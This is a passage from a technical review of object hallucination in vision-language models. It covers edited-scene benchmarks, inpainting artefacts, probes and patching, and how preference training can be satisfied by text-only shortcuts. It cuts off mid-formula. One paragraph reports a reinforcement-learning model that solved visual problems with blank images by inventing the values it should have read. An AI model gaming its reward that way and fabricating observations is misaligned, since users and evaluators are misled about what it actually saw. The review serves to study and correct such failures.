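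As with other detectors, a language prior can't explain these false reports. But the detectors may be bad at recognising small parts with unusual names. A detector that responds to "vertical stabiliser" by finding the aircraft will report the part whether or not it is there.

### Altered counts, colours and other facts

Another kind of edit keeps the objects in place but changes a familiar fact about one of them. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created pictures such as a chicken with three legs and a shoe with four Adidas stripes, and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. The models were right about every unaltered picture but only 17% of the time on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers on the altered pictures matched the familiar fact. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and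 96%, so some of the alterations were hard to see.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of generated pictures, one normal and one with an oddity such as a six-fingered hand, a mouse hunting a cat or a blue banana. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the odd pictures was 75% with yes/no questions and 67% with multiple choice, which was 16 and 25 points lower than on the normal ones. In multiple choice, depending on the model, 58% to 86% of the wrong answers on odd pictures were the familiar answer. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

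*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, which pairs original images with edited versions and covers missing parts, counts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 78% on the originals to 47% on the edits, and 51% of its answers on the edits matched the prior. For the 160 pictures with a missing part, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 84% to 53%. Seven of the eight did worse on these pictures when they saw both versions side by side, perhaps because the normal version reinforced the expectation. The prompts stated what is usual before asking the question, so the errors reflect pressure from the text as well as a learned expectation.

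These three tests mostly measure fixed knowledge about one kind of object, not expectations about which objects appear together. A model could therefore do badly on them and still rarely report a sink that isn't there when shown a kitchen. Reducing one problem won't necessarily reduce the other.

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. In the logo pictures, the background includes the car or shoe that identifies the brand. For flags and game boards, however, the team sometimes redrew the design until it no longer resembled the familiar one. The gain therefore combines the effects of removing context and making the object itself less recognisable.

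### How masks and inpainting mislead

An inpainting program has learned what usually fills a gap in a picture. If an editor erases a sink but leaves the faucet, the program may paint a new sink underneath, and a vision-language model that reports a sink would then be correct.

Better editors reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *ERASCORE* (2026) examines invented objects in the output of OmniPaint and ObjectClear, the two removal programs that people liked best in its comparison. An automatic check that treated the filled area as a single region was no better than chance at separating these failures from clean results (AUROC 0.48). When the check looked for separate objects within the area, its AUROC rose to 0.86.

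The filling can also follow the outline of the erased object, a fault that *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) proposes a way to correct. For example, if a bicycle is erased from in front of a wall, a bicycle-shaped patch of new wall still suggests a bicycle. Widening the mask, the area that the program fills, hides the outline and removes leftover edges, but it also erases more of the surroundings.

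A plain grey box over the sink avoids generated content, but it occludes the sink instead of removing it, like the man in front of the worktop. A wide box under a faucet even suggests a sink behind it. In a related experiment, Sun and colleagues pointed models to the edited region but did not use filled masks, because these could hide the evidence or reveal the edit.

Traces of editing can also make a test too easy, because a model may notice a smudge on the worktop and infer that someone has removed something. Luo and colleagues' annotators rated the signs of editing at 2.8 out of 5 for the edited pictures and 1.4 for the originals, so the traces were often noticeable. Since they could have helped the models find the missing parts, they are unlikely to explain the models' low scores. Traces are a greater problem for studies of internal activations, where a probe can learn to recognise edited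 pictures without any information about the missing part.

Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, tested what happens when a program repaints the centre of a picture without being told to remove an object. Captions changed, for example, from a man to a woman and from a blue and white plane to "a blue truck with a tail". In an image encoder, attention shifted most within the repainted area, and more in later layers than in early ones. Masks with hard edges did more damage than blurred ones. The study shows that an answer can change after an edit for reasons other than the removal of the intended object. It doesn't show how often invisible traces of repainting alone mislead a model, because some of the new captions may accurately describe what the program painted.

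### Controls for a test with edited scenes

A test should include the unedited original of every edited scene, because a model that answers "no" to every question will fail on the originals. Yang and colleagues' yes/no test lacks this control.

People who don't know which pictures are edited should answer the same questions as the models, because they can find leftover fragments, invented objects and doubtful labels. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, showed each participant only one version of a scene, so nobody could notice a removal by remembering the original. They also discarded masks that covered more than 30% of a picture, because filling such large holes often produces new content.

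An edit should change only what the researcher intends. Generators such as Nano Banana 2 often return the whole picture at a new resolution, so the original and the edit can differ everywhere. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check that requires enough change inside the target area and very little outside it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method, which is to cut out a square around the object, fill the hole and leave all pixels outside the square unchanged.

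Making an edit of equal size elsewhere in the picture separates the effect of the missing object from the effect of editing. Asking about an absent object that doesn't fit the scene shows how readily the model says "yes" in general. This object should be about as large and as easy to recognise as the expected one, so for a kitchen, a suitcase is better than a zebra. The table gives invented results for a set of kitchens that each have a stove and a metal tray but no sink.

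| Further edit | Question | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is there a sink? | 40% |
| Erase the stove | Is there a sink? | 15% |
| Erase an equal area of plain wall | Is there a sink? | 38% |
| None | Is there a suitcase? | 3% |

Erasing the stove lowers the false reports by 25 points, but erasing a piece of wall lowers them by 2, so the stove itself accounts for about 23 points. The suitcase shows that the model doesn't say "yes" to everything. The remaining 15% may come from the rest of the kitchen, the tray or traces of the erased sink. Erasing the tray in another set of pictures would help to separate these causes.

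The researcher should also vary the wording of the question, because wording can change the result as much as the picture does. When Luo and colleagues told the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B that it was a careful visual inspector and asked it to think step by step, its success rate on the edits rose from 29% to 46%. Its wrong "not visible" answers on the originals also rose, from 3% to 7.5%, so part of the gain came from the model answering "not visible" more often overall. In the kitchen test, if the stove affects only yes/no answers, the effect may depend on the word "sink" in the question. Free descriptions of the same pictures would show whether the model also mentions a sink without being asked about one.

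## Whether the image evidence is missed or overruled

A model that reports a sink on a clearly empty worktop may have missed the evidence or overruled it. If it missed the evidence, its internal activations don't register the empty worktop, and it answers from the rest of the kitchen. If it overruled the evidence, the activations do register the empty worktop, but the readout, the computation that turns activations into an answer, favours the expectation. In the log-odds identity, missed evidence is a log likelihood ratio that is too close to zero inside the model, and overruled evidence is an adequate ratio that gets too little weight relative to the prior.

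A better image encoder could help a model that misses the evidence, but not one that detects it and overrules it. Both kinds of model give the same wrong "yes", so researchers have to examine their internal activity to tell them apart.

### A probe for masked dogs

Each layer of a model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every image patch and every word. A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on these hidden states to detect whether an object is present in the image. It computes a weighted sum w · h + b from a hidden state h and answers "present" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. If the probe does well on new images, the hidden states contain information about the object in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

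In their 2025 work on training bias, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect dogs from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 7,000 MSCOCO photographs, half of them with a dog, and the question "Is there a dog in the image?" They then tested the probes on 177 other photographs in which they had covered the dog with a black rectangle. Probes on the image patches were correct on all 177 in the early layers of the language model and on 94.9% in the last layer (nine errors). The model's own answers were correct on 80.8% (34 errors).

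The experiment doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the bias lies mainly in the language-modelling head, the final step that scores possible next words. No test image shows a dog, so a probe that always output "absent" would score 100%, and the probes may require stronger evidence than the model does to output "present". The probes also average the hidden states over many positions, whereas the head receives only the vector at the last position. If the information never reaches that position in full, the fault lies in the layers before the head. The test covers only one model and one easily recognised animal.

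They also looked at the logits while the model captioned a picture of a remote control, a bed and a person. Among objects not in the picture, those that often accompany a remote control, such as a TV and a laptop, had higher logits than the others. This is a co-occurrence prior in the model's scores. But a model that combined scene and evidence correctly would also score a TV above a zebra in a bedroom, so we can't conclude from the ranking alone that the prior overrode the image evidence. The difference may also already exist in the vector that the head receives.

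### What the encoder detects

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested the vision encoder separately. They took the random-object questions from POPE that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and checked whether the similarity score from its CLIP encoder was enough to answer them. CLIP answered 83% of these questions correctly, so they conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

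Their other figures contradict this conclusion. CLIP's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) was 83.7% and its recall was 98.3%. These values fit an accuracy of 83% only if about 82% of the questions were about objects that were present and that LLaVA-1.5 had missed, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 82%. CLIP rejected only about 15% of the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly reported, which means the encoder's similarity score mostly repeated the actual object hallucinations. That doesn't prove that the encoder missed the evidence either, because LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use that score.

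Ren and colleagues also compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the picture. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two averaged 0.11 for wrong answers and 0.28 for right ones. They take the lower divergence for wrong answers as a sign that language priors dominate when the model errs. But the text-only input was a question such as "Is there an elephant in the image?", which names no scene. The comparison can therefore detect a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" about elephants, but not an expectation based on the scene being a kitchen or a savannah. Since most of the wrong answers were misses, the leaning was probably often towards "no".

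Their remedy changes the logits before the model picks a word:

new logits = logits with picture + α · (logits with picture − logits without picture)

On POPE's adversarial questions about MSCOCO pictures, the best version raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.8%. The gain may come from sharper probabilities rather than from removing a prior. With α = 1, the logits with the picture count double, which makes the most probable answer even more probable. The baseline sampled its answers from their probabilities, so this sharpening alone would have prevented some of its errors.

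### Neurons that respond to absent objects

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for individual neurons that signal when something named in the text is missing from the image. A neuron is one number in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position separately. The team built 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. They recorded the value of each neuron in LLaVA-1.5 at the word "bed", with and without a bed in the image.

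To score a neuron, they sorted its activations into bins and measured how little the two distributions overlap:

S = 1 − Σ √(p · q)

Here p is the share of activations that fall in a given bin with the object, q is the share without it, and the sum runs over all bins. A score of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means no overlap. The middle layers had the most neurons with high scores.

Kim and colleagues then silenced 900 of these neurons, about 0.25% of the total. The share of correct "no" answers fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, while correct "yes" answers rose slightly, from 95.2% to 96.0%. Doubling the neurons' activations raised correct "no" answers to 50.5%. Silencing or doubling randomly chosen neurons changed the results by at most half a point. The model therefore uses these neurons when it answers "no", although it still gives most of its correct "no" answers without them.

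However, the team selected the neurons using only questions that the model had answered correctly. In those cases the answer is always "no" when the object is absent, so the neurons could be part of what produces "no" and might not activate when the model hallucinates.

In a further experiment that bears on that doubt, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the neurons and replaced the model's answers with the classifier's. The table shows the results for POPE's adversarial questions. The last column gives sensitivity, d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution.

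| Model | Hit rate, model → classifier | False-alarm rate, model → classifier | d', model → classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7% → 78.2% | 31.2% → 8.5% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.8% → 77.5% | 18.1% → 6.0% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 92.9% → 73.7% | 45.2% → 7.5% | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.7% → 72.4% | 34.8% → 7.7% | 1.4 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6% → 76.5% | 10.9% → 5.5% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
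| Gemma3-12B | 85.1% → 78.0% | 20.7% → 10.1% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

The classifier output "yes" less often for both present and absent objects, so much of the drop in false alarms comes from a stricter criterion. But sensitivity also rose clearly for LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. These models had information about absent objects that their answers didn't reflect. POPE's photographs are unedited, so the classifier can't have succeeded by detecting traces of an edit. For Qwen2-VL and Gemma3, the gain is too small to support the same conclusion.

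The scene still influences the neurons, though. For LLaVA-1.5, the classifier's false alarm rate rose from 2.5% for random objects to 8.5% for companions, and the model's own rose by a similar proportion, from 11.4% to 31.2%. The expectation seems to have entered the hidden states before the readout, so even a perfect readout of these neurons would report some absent companions.

### Restoring and weakening parts of the model

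Activation patching tests whether a part of a model affects the answer, which a probe can't do. A researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to five open models and 1,000 adversarial POPE questions:

1. They ran the model normally and saved the output of every component, meaning the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer.
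2. They ran it again with so much random noise in the patch vectors that its accuracy fell to chance.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back the saved output of one component.

Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A component's indirect effect is Δ in step 3 minus Δ in step 2. If Δ is 0 in the noisy run and 0.8 after the team restores a component, that component carries information that favours the correct answer.

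In each model, 26 to 48 components had clearly different effects when the model answered correctly than when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues assigned those with a larger effect on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and the rest to a "hallucination pathway". When the models hallucinated, the grounding components on average pushed towards the wrong answer. They infer that the visual evidence is not missing in these cases, and that the grounding components have come to follow the model's learned priors.

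A simpler explanation is that restoring part of a normal run tends to move the answer towards the one the model gave in that run, which here was wrong. If an encoder represented a metal tray as a sink, the components that pass on its output would also push towards "yes", even with no expectation overruling the image evidence.

The team then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying the output of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA-v1.6, they did this only for the ten strongest components. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-Vision, where false alarms fell by 76%, from 18.4% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed almost the same. When a test set has equal numbers of present and absent objects, fewer false alarms at the same accuracy means the model also misses more of the present objects. The hit rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming half of the questions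 were about present objects.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |

The intervention mainly made the models less likely to answer "yes". Weakening the same number of random components did not reduce false alarms, so the chosen components do matter. But they don't seem to be specific to expectations about the scene. In Llama-3.2-Vision, weakening them cut false alarms by 76% for companions, 74% for popular objects and 80% for random objects. If they had carried the expectation that a kitchen has a sink, the cut should have been largest for companions.

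### Missing parts in Qwen3-VL-8B

Luo and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model that answered correctly on 29% of their edited pictures. They trained it to tell edits from originals using the model's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. They had 448 pairs and never trained and tested the probe on the same photograph.

They also used the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's own language-modelling head to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. Here it gives the probability of "not visible" among the three permitted answers. Finally, they measured the model's immediate answer, which is the same probability at the model's output when it has to answer without reasoning first.

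| Measure | AUROC, edits against originals |
|---|---|
| Probe, layer 1 | 0.87 |
| Probe, layers 2 to 36 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Logit lens, layers 1 to 32 | 0.29 to 0.64 |
| Logit lens, layers 33 to 36 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Immediate answer | 0.82 |

The earlier layers may contain the information despite the low logit lens values, because they need not store it in the format that the head uses. The more important result is that the probe, using the hidden state, separates the two sets of pictures better than the model's immediate answer does.

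The 29% success rate after reasoning doesn't by itself show a larger loss than the AUROC does, because a success rate depends on how much evidence a model requires and an AUROC doesn't. If the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a d' of about 1.3, and the answers after reasoning (29% correct on edits, 3% wrong "not visible" answers on originals) correspond to a d' of about 1.35. The model therefore separates the pictures about equally well with and without reasoning. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, it would be right on about three quarters of both the edits and the originals.

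Steering tests whether a pattern in the hidden states can change the answer. A researcher adds a fixed vector v, scaled by α, to the hidden state h at some layer, h' = h + α · v, and lets the model continue. Luo and colleagues tried two vectors on 179 held-out pairs. One was the average difference between the hidden states of edits and originals, and the other was the direction the probe learned.

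Adding the average difference at layer 27 raised correct "not visible" answers after reasoning from 27.9% to 65.2%, but it also raised wrong "not visible" answers on the originals from 2.8% to 21.8%. The average of the two accuracies rose from 62.6% to 71.7%, which Luo and colleagues count as recovering part of the gap. But d' went from 1.3 to 1.2, so the model became more likely to answer "not visible" without getting better at detecting missing parts, as one would expect from adding the same vector to every picture.

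At layer 27, the probe's direction best separated the pictures but had no such effect on the reasoned answers. Its strongest version slightly lowered the share of correct "not visible" answers, from 27.9% to 25.1%. At layer 18, the direction did change the immediate answers, again for edits and originals together.

### Traces of the edit

Every edited picture lacks a part and no original does, so the probe could have separated them by traces of the editing rather than by the missing part. The team resized each edit to match its original before recording hidden states, but resizing can leave traces of its own.

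Two results suggest that such traces matter. The probe already reached 0.87 after the first layer, where the last position has had only one chance to draw on the image patches. That seems early for a model to have detected that a kettle lacks a spout. The team also trained probes on the hidden states of the patches themselves. A probe on the area of the missing part reached an AUROC of 0.727, and one on a distant area reached 0.734. If the probes were detecting the part's absence, the first area should have been more informative.

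These patch probes differ from the probe at the last position, so they don't prove that it relied on traces. But they do mean that 0.89 to 0.94 can't be taken as a measure of how well the model registers absence. The team kept photographs separate and checked that the probe fails with shuffled labels, which guards against overfitting but not against this problem.

Even without traces, the probe's result would not show that the model had enough evidence to outweigh its prior. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.92 means that a typical edited picture lowers the odds that the part is present by a factor of about seven. Prior odds of 99 to 1, as for the skateboard's wheels, would fall to about 14 to 1, so "visible" would still be the better answer. A model with this much internal evidence would have registered the absence only weakly and would be right to follow its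 prior. People noticed almost all of the missing parts, so the pictures contain much stronger evidence, and some of it must be lost before the hidden state that the probe used.

### Blue bananas

Studies of unusual colours give clearer support to the idea that models overrule evidence. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of the visible colour and the usual one ("blue" and "yellow" for the banana) at each layer. On average, the visible colour overtook the usual one between 36% and 71% of the way through the model. At the last layer, the visible colour scored higher for 58% of the pictures in the weakest model and 96% in the strongest.

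Linear probes could identify the colour after a tenth of the layers, with an AUROC above 0.86, and almost perfectly by the middle layers. Their confidence was nearly the same whether the model got the picture right or wrong, so the hidden states probably encoded "blue" even when the model answered "yellow". The dog and missing-part experiments lack this check on the model's errors.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Across seven models, the final gap between the two logits predicted success well (rank correlation 0.85), while the strength of the internal difference between blue and yellow bananas did not (0.20). But a model succeeds when "blue" has the higher final logit, so the gap is nearly a measure of success itself.

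In the patching experiment, the team ran the model on an image of a yellow banana and inserted the resulting hidden states at one layer of a run on an image of a blue banana. In nine models, this changed 60 to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing the hidden states at only the last position changed at most 1% of answers. In most models, replacing them at only the image positions had nearly the full effect.

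The experiment shows that the colour information is still spread over the image positions at that depth. It doesn't show that a prior overrules this information, because the inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana. For the same reason, it means little that none of the 900 answers changed from "yellow" to "blue". A colourless picture of a banana would be a better source, because the answer "yellow" would then have to come from the model's prior.

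Steering raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 points in three small models. In the best case, it corrected 14 of 293 answers and made three correct answers wrong.

### Repeated answers and training on text alone

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, studied a wider range of oddities, including wrong counts and a chair that floats in the air. They asked three models each multiple-choice question eight times, with some randomness in the answers, and measured how firmly the models stuck to the usual answer. If p of n answers choose the usual option, then for that question

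prior-lock@k = C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The published figure is the average over all questions. It estimates the probability that k answers in a row all follow the prior. If six of eight answers say that the chair is on the floor, prior-lock@1 is 75%, prior-lock@2 is 15/28 or 54%, and prior-lock@8 is zero.

Sampling eight answers instead of one lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points and raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence and that the language prior suppresses it. But randomness alone produces the same pattern, so a correct answer that turns up once in eight tries may be a lucky guess. A model that guessed at random among four options would give at least one correct answer in eight tries 90% of the time, and its prior-lock would drop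 from 25% to almost zero.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained only the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B, using written descriptions of odd scenes, and left the encoder and projector unchanged. Accuracy on pictures of odd scenes rose from 54.7% to 67.3% on one multiple-choice test and from 70.5% to 87.5% on another. Accuracy on the first test's matching normal pictures stayed at 94%, so the model had not just learned to pick the strange option. Since the encoder's output was the same before and after training, it must have contained evidence that the language model had not used. The experiment doesn't show where in the language model the fault lies, because training may have changed how early layers extract information from the patches as well as how later layers weigh it against the prior.

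These results mostly concern fixed knowledge about single objects, so they may not carry over to objects that a scene suggests but does not contain. To see that a banana is blue, a model only needs to find blue pixels in one place. To see that a sink is missing, it has to establish that nothing on the worktop looks like a sink, which depends on details that a coarse encoder may lose. A written description can train a model to accept a stated oddity, but it does not train it to notice that something is absent.

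### From what a probe can read to what a model knows

A model's hidden states contain a lot of information that the model never uses. A probe could probably learn to tell from them whether a photograph had passed through an image generator, but few people would conclude that the model knows which photographs are edited. Saying that a model knows a worktop is empty requires evidence that it uses that information in its answers.

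A probe should be trained on unedited images of kitchens with and without sinks. The researcher can then test it on kitchens where the sink has been erased and on kitchens where only a piece of wall beside the sink has been erased. If the probe reports "no sink" for 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it detects the missing sink. If it reports "no sink" for half of the second group, it is reacting to the editing. The result should also hold when the first group is limited to kitchens where the model itself still answers "yes", because only those can show that the model had the evidence and overruled it.

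An intervention then has to show that the model uses the information. Removing that information should lower d', meaning the model gets worse at telling kitchens with sinks from kitchens without them, and not just make it answer "yes" more often. Silencing the neurons that Kim and colleagues found comes closest to such a test, but it lowered d' only from 1.6 to 1.5. These tests require access to hidden states, so nobody outside the companies can run them on most of the models deployed in late 2026.

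## What preference training rewards, and how it can be satisfied without the image

If the worse caption in a preference pair mentions a sink that isn't in the picture, the model can satisfy the pair either by using the picture better or by writing "sink" less often, whatever the picture shows.

### The DPO loss and one pair of captions

For a picture x, a request q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

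−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), with r(y) = β · log [p(y | x, q) / p_ref(y | x, q)]

- p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer.
- p_ref is the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- r is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- β is a positive number, often 0.1. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to lower the loss by a given amount.
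- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a picture shows a kitchen with a stove and a window but no sink. The preferred caption is "A kitchen with a stove and a window" and the rejected one is "A kitchen with a stove and a sink". The captions differ only in the last word, so the probabilities of the earlier words cancel in the loss. In the earlier example with three possible words, "sink" had a probability of 67% and "window" 24%. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

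If training lowers the logit of "sink" from 3 to 1, its probability falls to 21% and that of "window" rises to 58%. The log ratios are then −1.14 and +0.86, which differ by 2. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.2), or 0.60. The loss keeps falling as this gap widens, without ever reaching a minimum.

### Three ways to satisfy the same pair

The loss depends on how far the log odds of "sink" fall, and the reason for the fall doesn't enter into it. Following the log-odds identity, one can write

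log odds of "sink" = a · (image evidence) + b · (scene prior) + k

where k is a constant for the word, the same in every picture. Take a model that gives the image evidence 0.4 of its proper weight and the prior twice its proper weight, with k = 0. For the sharp kitchen with an unbroken worktop, the evidence is −4.6 and the prior 1.4, so the log odds are about 0.9 and the model reports a sink. Training has to lower them by 2, as in the caption example.

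The table compares three ways of doing this. It adds two pictures, one of another kitchen and one of a garage, each with a small but real sink for which the image evidence is +3. We assume that 5% of garage photographs show a sink.

| Model | a | b | k | Kitchen, no sink | Kitchen, small sink | Garage, small sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 72% | 98% | 1% |
| More weight on the image | 0.83 | 2 | 0 | 26% | 99% | 3% |
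| Weaker prior | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0 | 26% | 88% | 39% |
| Lower constant | 0.4 | 2 | −2 | 26% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4% | 99% | 51% |

All three trained models have the same loss on the pair. Only the first becomes more confident about the small sink in the kitchen. The other two become less confident, and if training lowered their log odds by another 2, the probability would drop to 49% and they would start to miss the sink. A test that uses only kitchens can't distinguish these two, because the scene prior is also a constant when the scene stays the same. Testing them on the garage can, because a weaker prior makes the sink there much easier to report, while a lower constant makes it harder.

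A second pair could remove the ambiguity by showing the same kitchen with a sink and preferring the caption that mentions it. Any improvement on the first pair from lowering b or k would then be offset on the second, so only a larger a would reduce the total loss. But if a dataset mostly contains pairs in which "sink" is the mistake, a lower constant satisfies nearly all of them.

A general shift of this kind appears in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which used pictures and texts that contradict each other. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text in one input order and the picture in the other. DPO on 1,834 pairs, in which the rejected answer followed a misleading picture, made the model follow such pictures less. But it only slightly reduced the preference for the picture in the order where the model had followed the picture, and it strengthened the preference for the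 text in the other order.

### Preferences that the text gives away

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for one answer over another into two parts:

log [p(y⁺ | x, q) / p(y⁻ | x, q)] = log [p(y⁺ | q) / p(y⁻ | q)] + image part

The first term on the right is the preference without a picture, and the image part is what the picture adds. DPO rewards growth in their sum, so growth in the first term alone can satisfy the objective. The constant k belongs to the first term, while the scene prior belongs mostly to the image part because the model uses the picture to identify the room as a kitchen.

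How far the first term can go depends on whether the preferred answer can be identified from the text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* with reward models, which score answers and learn from the same kind of pairs. They built the models from InternVL2-8B and trained and tested them on three collections of pairs, with and without the pictures.

| Collection | Preferred answer identified, with pictures | Without pictures |
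|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Removing every picture lowered accuracy by less than two points. POVID creates its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, and the insertions evidently have a recognisable style. Length explains little of the accuracy without pictures, because accuracy stayed high when the team balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The cues are also specific to each collection. When the team took models trained with pictures and tested them on a different collection, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%.

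These results come from reward models, so they show that the shortcut is available, but not that DPO teaches a captioning model to use it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested DPO itself in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. Both models then answered questions about images in MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

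This result does not prove that DPO ignores the image, though it is often cited as proof. Training with pictures raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 on a 96-question test, so there was little improvement for the pictures to explain. The result also comes from only one model, with 3 billion parameters. Still, together with the reward-model results, it makes it likely that much of what DPO teaches on such data could be learned from text.

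Models trained by reinforcement learning can take a similar shortcut. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) describes a model that often solved visual problems when the image was blank or missing, sometimes by inventing the values it should have read from the image.

### Comparing pictures instead of answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the picture changes:

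−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x′, y⁺))

Here x is the original picture and x′ is a poorer version made by randomly cropping 0–20% of it. To lower this loss, the model has to make the preferred caption more likely given x than given x′. The constant k cancels because the caption is the same in both terms.

The next table gives two of their measures: CHAIRs on Object HalBench and coverage on AMBER. Object HalBench is a set of 300 requests for descriptions. Coverage is the share of the objects in AMBER's about 1,000 annotated pictures that the model mentions.

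| Model | Descriptions with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, so part of its improvement probably comes from mentioning fewer objects, although Wang and colleagues call the loss minor. LLaVA-1.5's coverage did not fall below its starting value, which is better evidence that the model became more selective. On the 12 MMHal-Bench questions that falsely presuppose something about the picture, Bunny's score rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, compared with 1.50 after ordinary DPO.

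Comparing pictures does not isolate the evidence about the sink, though. If the crop removes the stove and the cupboards, the cropped picture no longer looks like a kitchen. The model can then satisfy the comparison by relying more on the scene, because "a stove and a window" is a likelier caption for a kitchen than for an unrecognisable surface. The comparison also uses only the preferred caption, which never contains the word "sink". Such a method can therefore increase the picture's influence while leaving the scene prior unchanged, or even strengthening it.

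Feng and colleagues try to remove more specific content. They hide a random 9% of the picture 30 times and keep the version that CLIP rates as least similar to the original. This favors hiding whatever changes CLIP's vector most, which may be the main object or the clearest sign of the setting. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with an absent object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. Coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%, which they attribute to a somewhat conservative strategy.

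The two teams disagree about how much comparing pictures contributes. In Bunny, removing this comparison raised the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 27.0% to 40.3%, close to the 44.3% for ordinary DPO. Feng and colleagues used AMBER's object-level score, which was 7.8% for the untrained model, 1.9% with their full method and 2.5% without the comparison of pictures. Most of their gain therefore came from comparing answers. The difference in results may have several causes, because Feng and colleagues drew their pairs from a different collection, trained all the parameters and changed the form of the loss. Ordinary pairs can clearly reduce hallucinations a great deal, but how they do so is still an open question.

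In a plot of the vectors that LLaVA-1.5 produces for 200 pictures, some original and some with key content removed, the two groups largely overlapped both before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). This suggests that DPO did little to separate them, but a small difference that matters to the answer could be invisible in such a plot.

### Contextual preference gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measure how much an extra piece of context strengthens a model's preference. Their pairs come with a correct partial description of the picture. Write x for the full input of picture, request and description, and x′ for the same input without the description. The contextual preference gain is

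CPG = [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] − [r(x′, y⁺) − r(x′, y⁻)]

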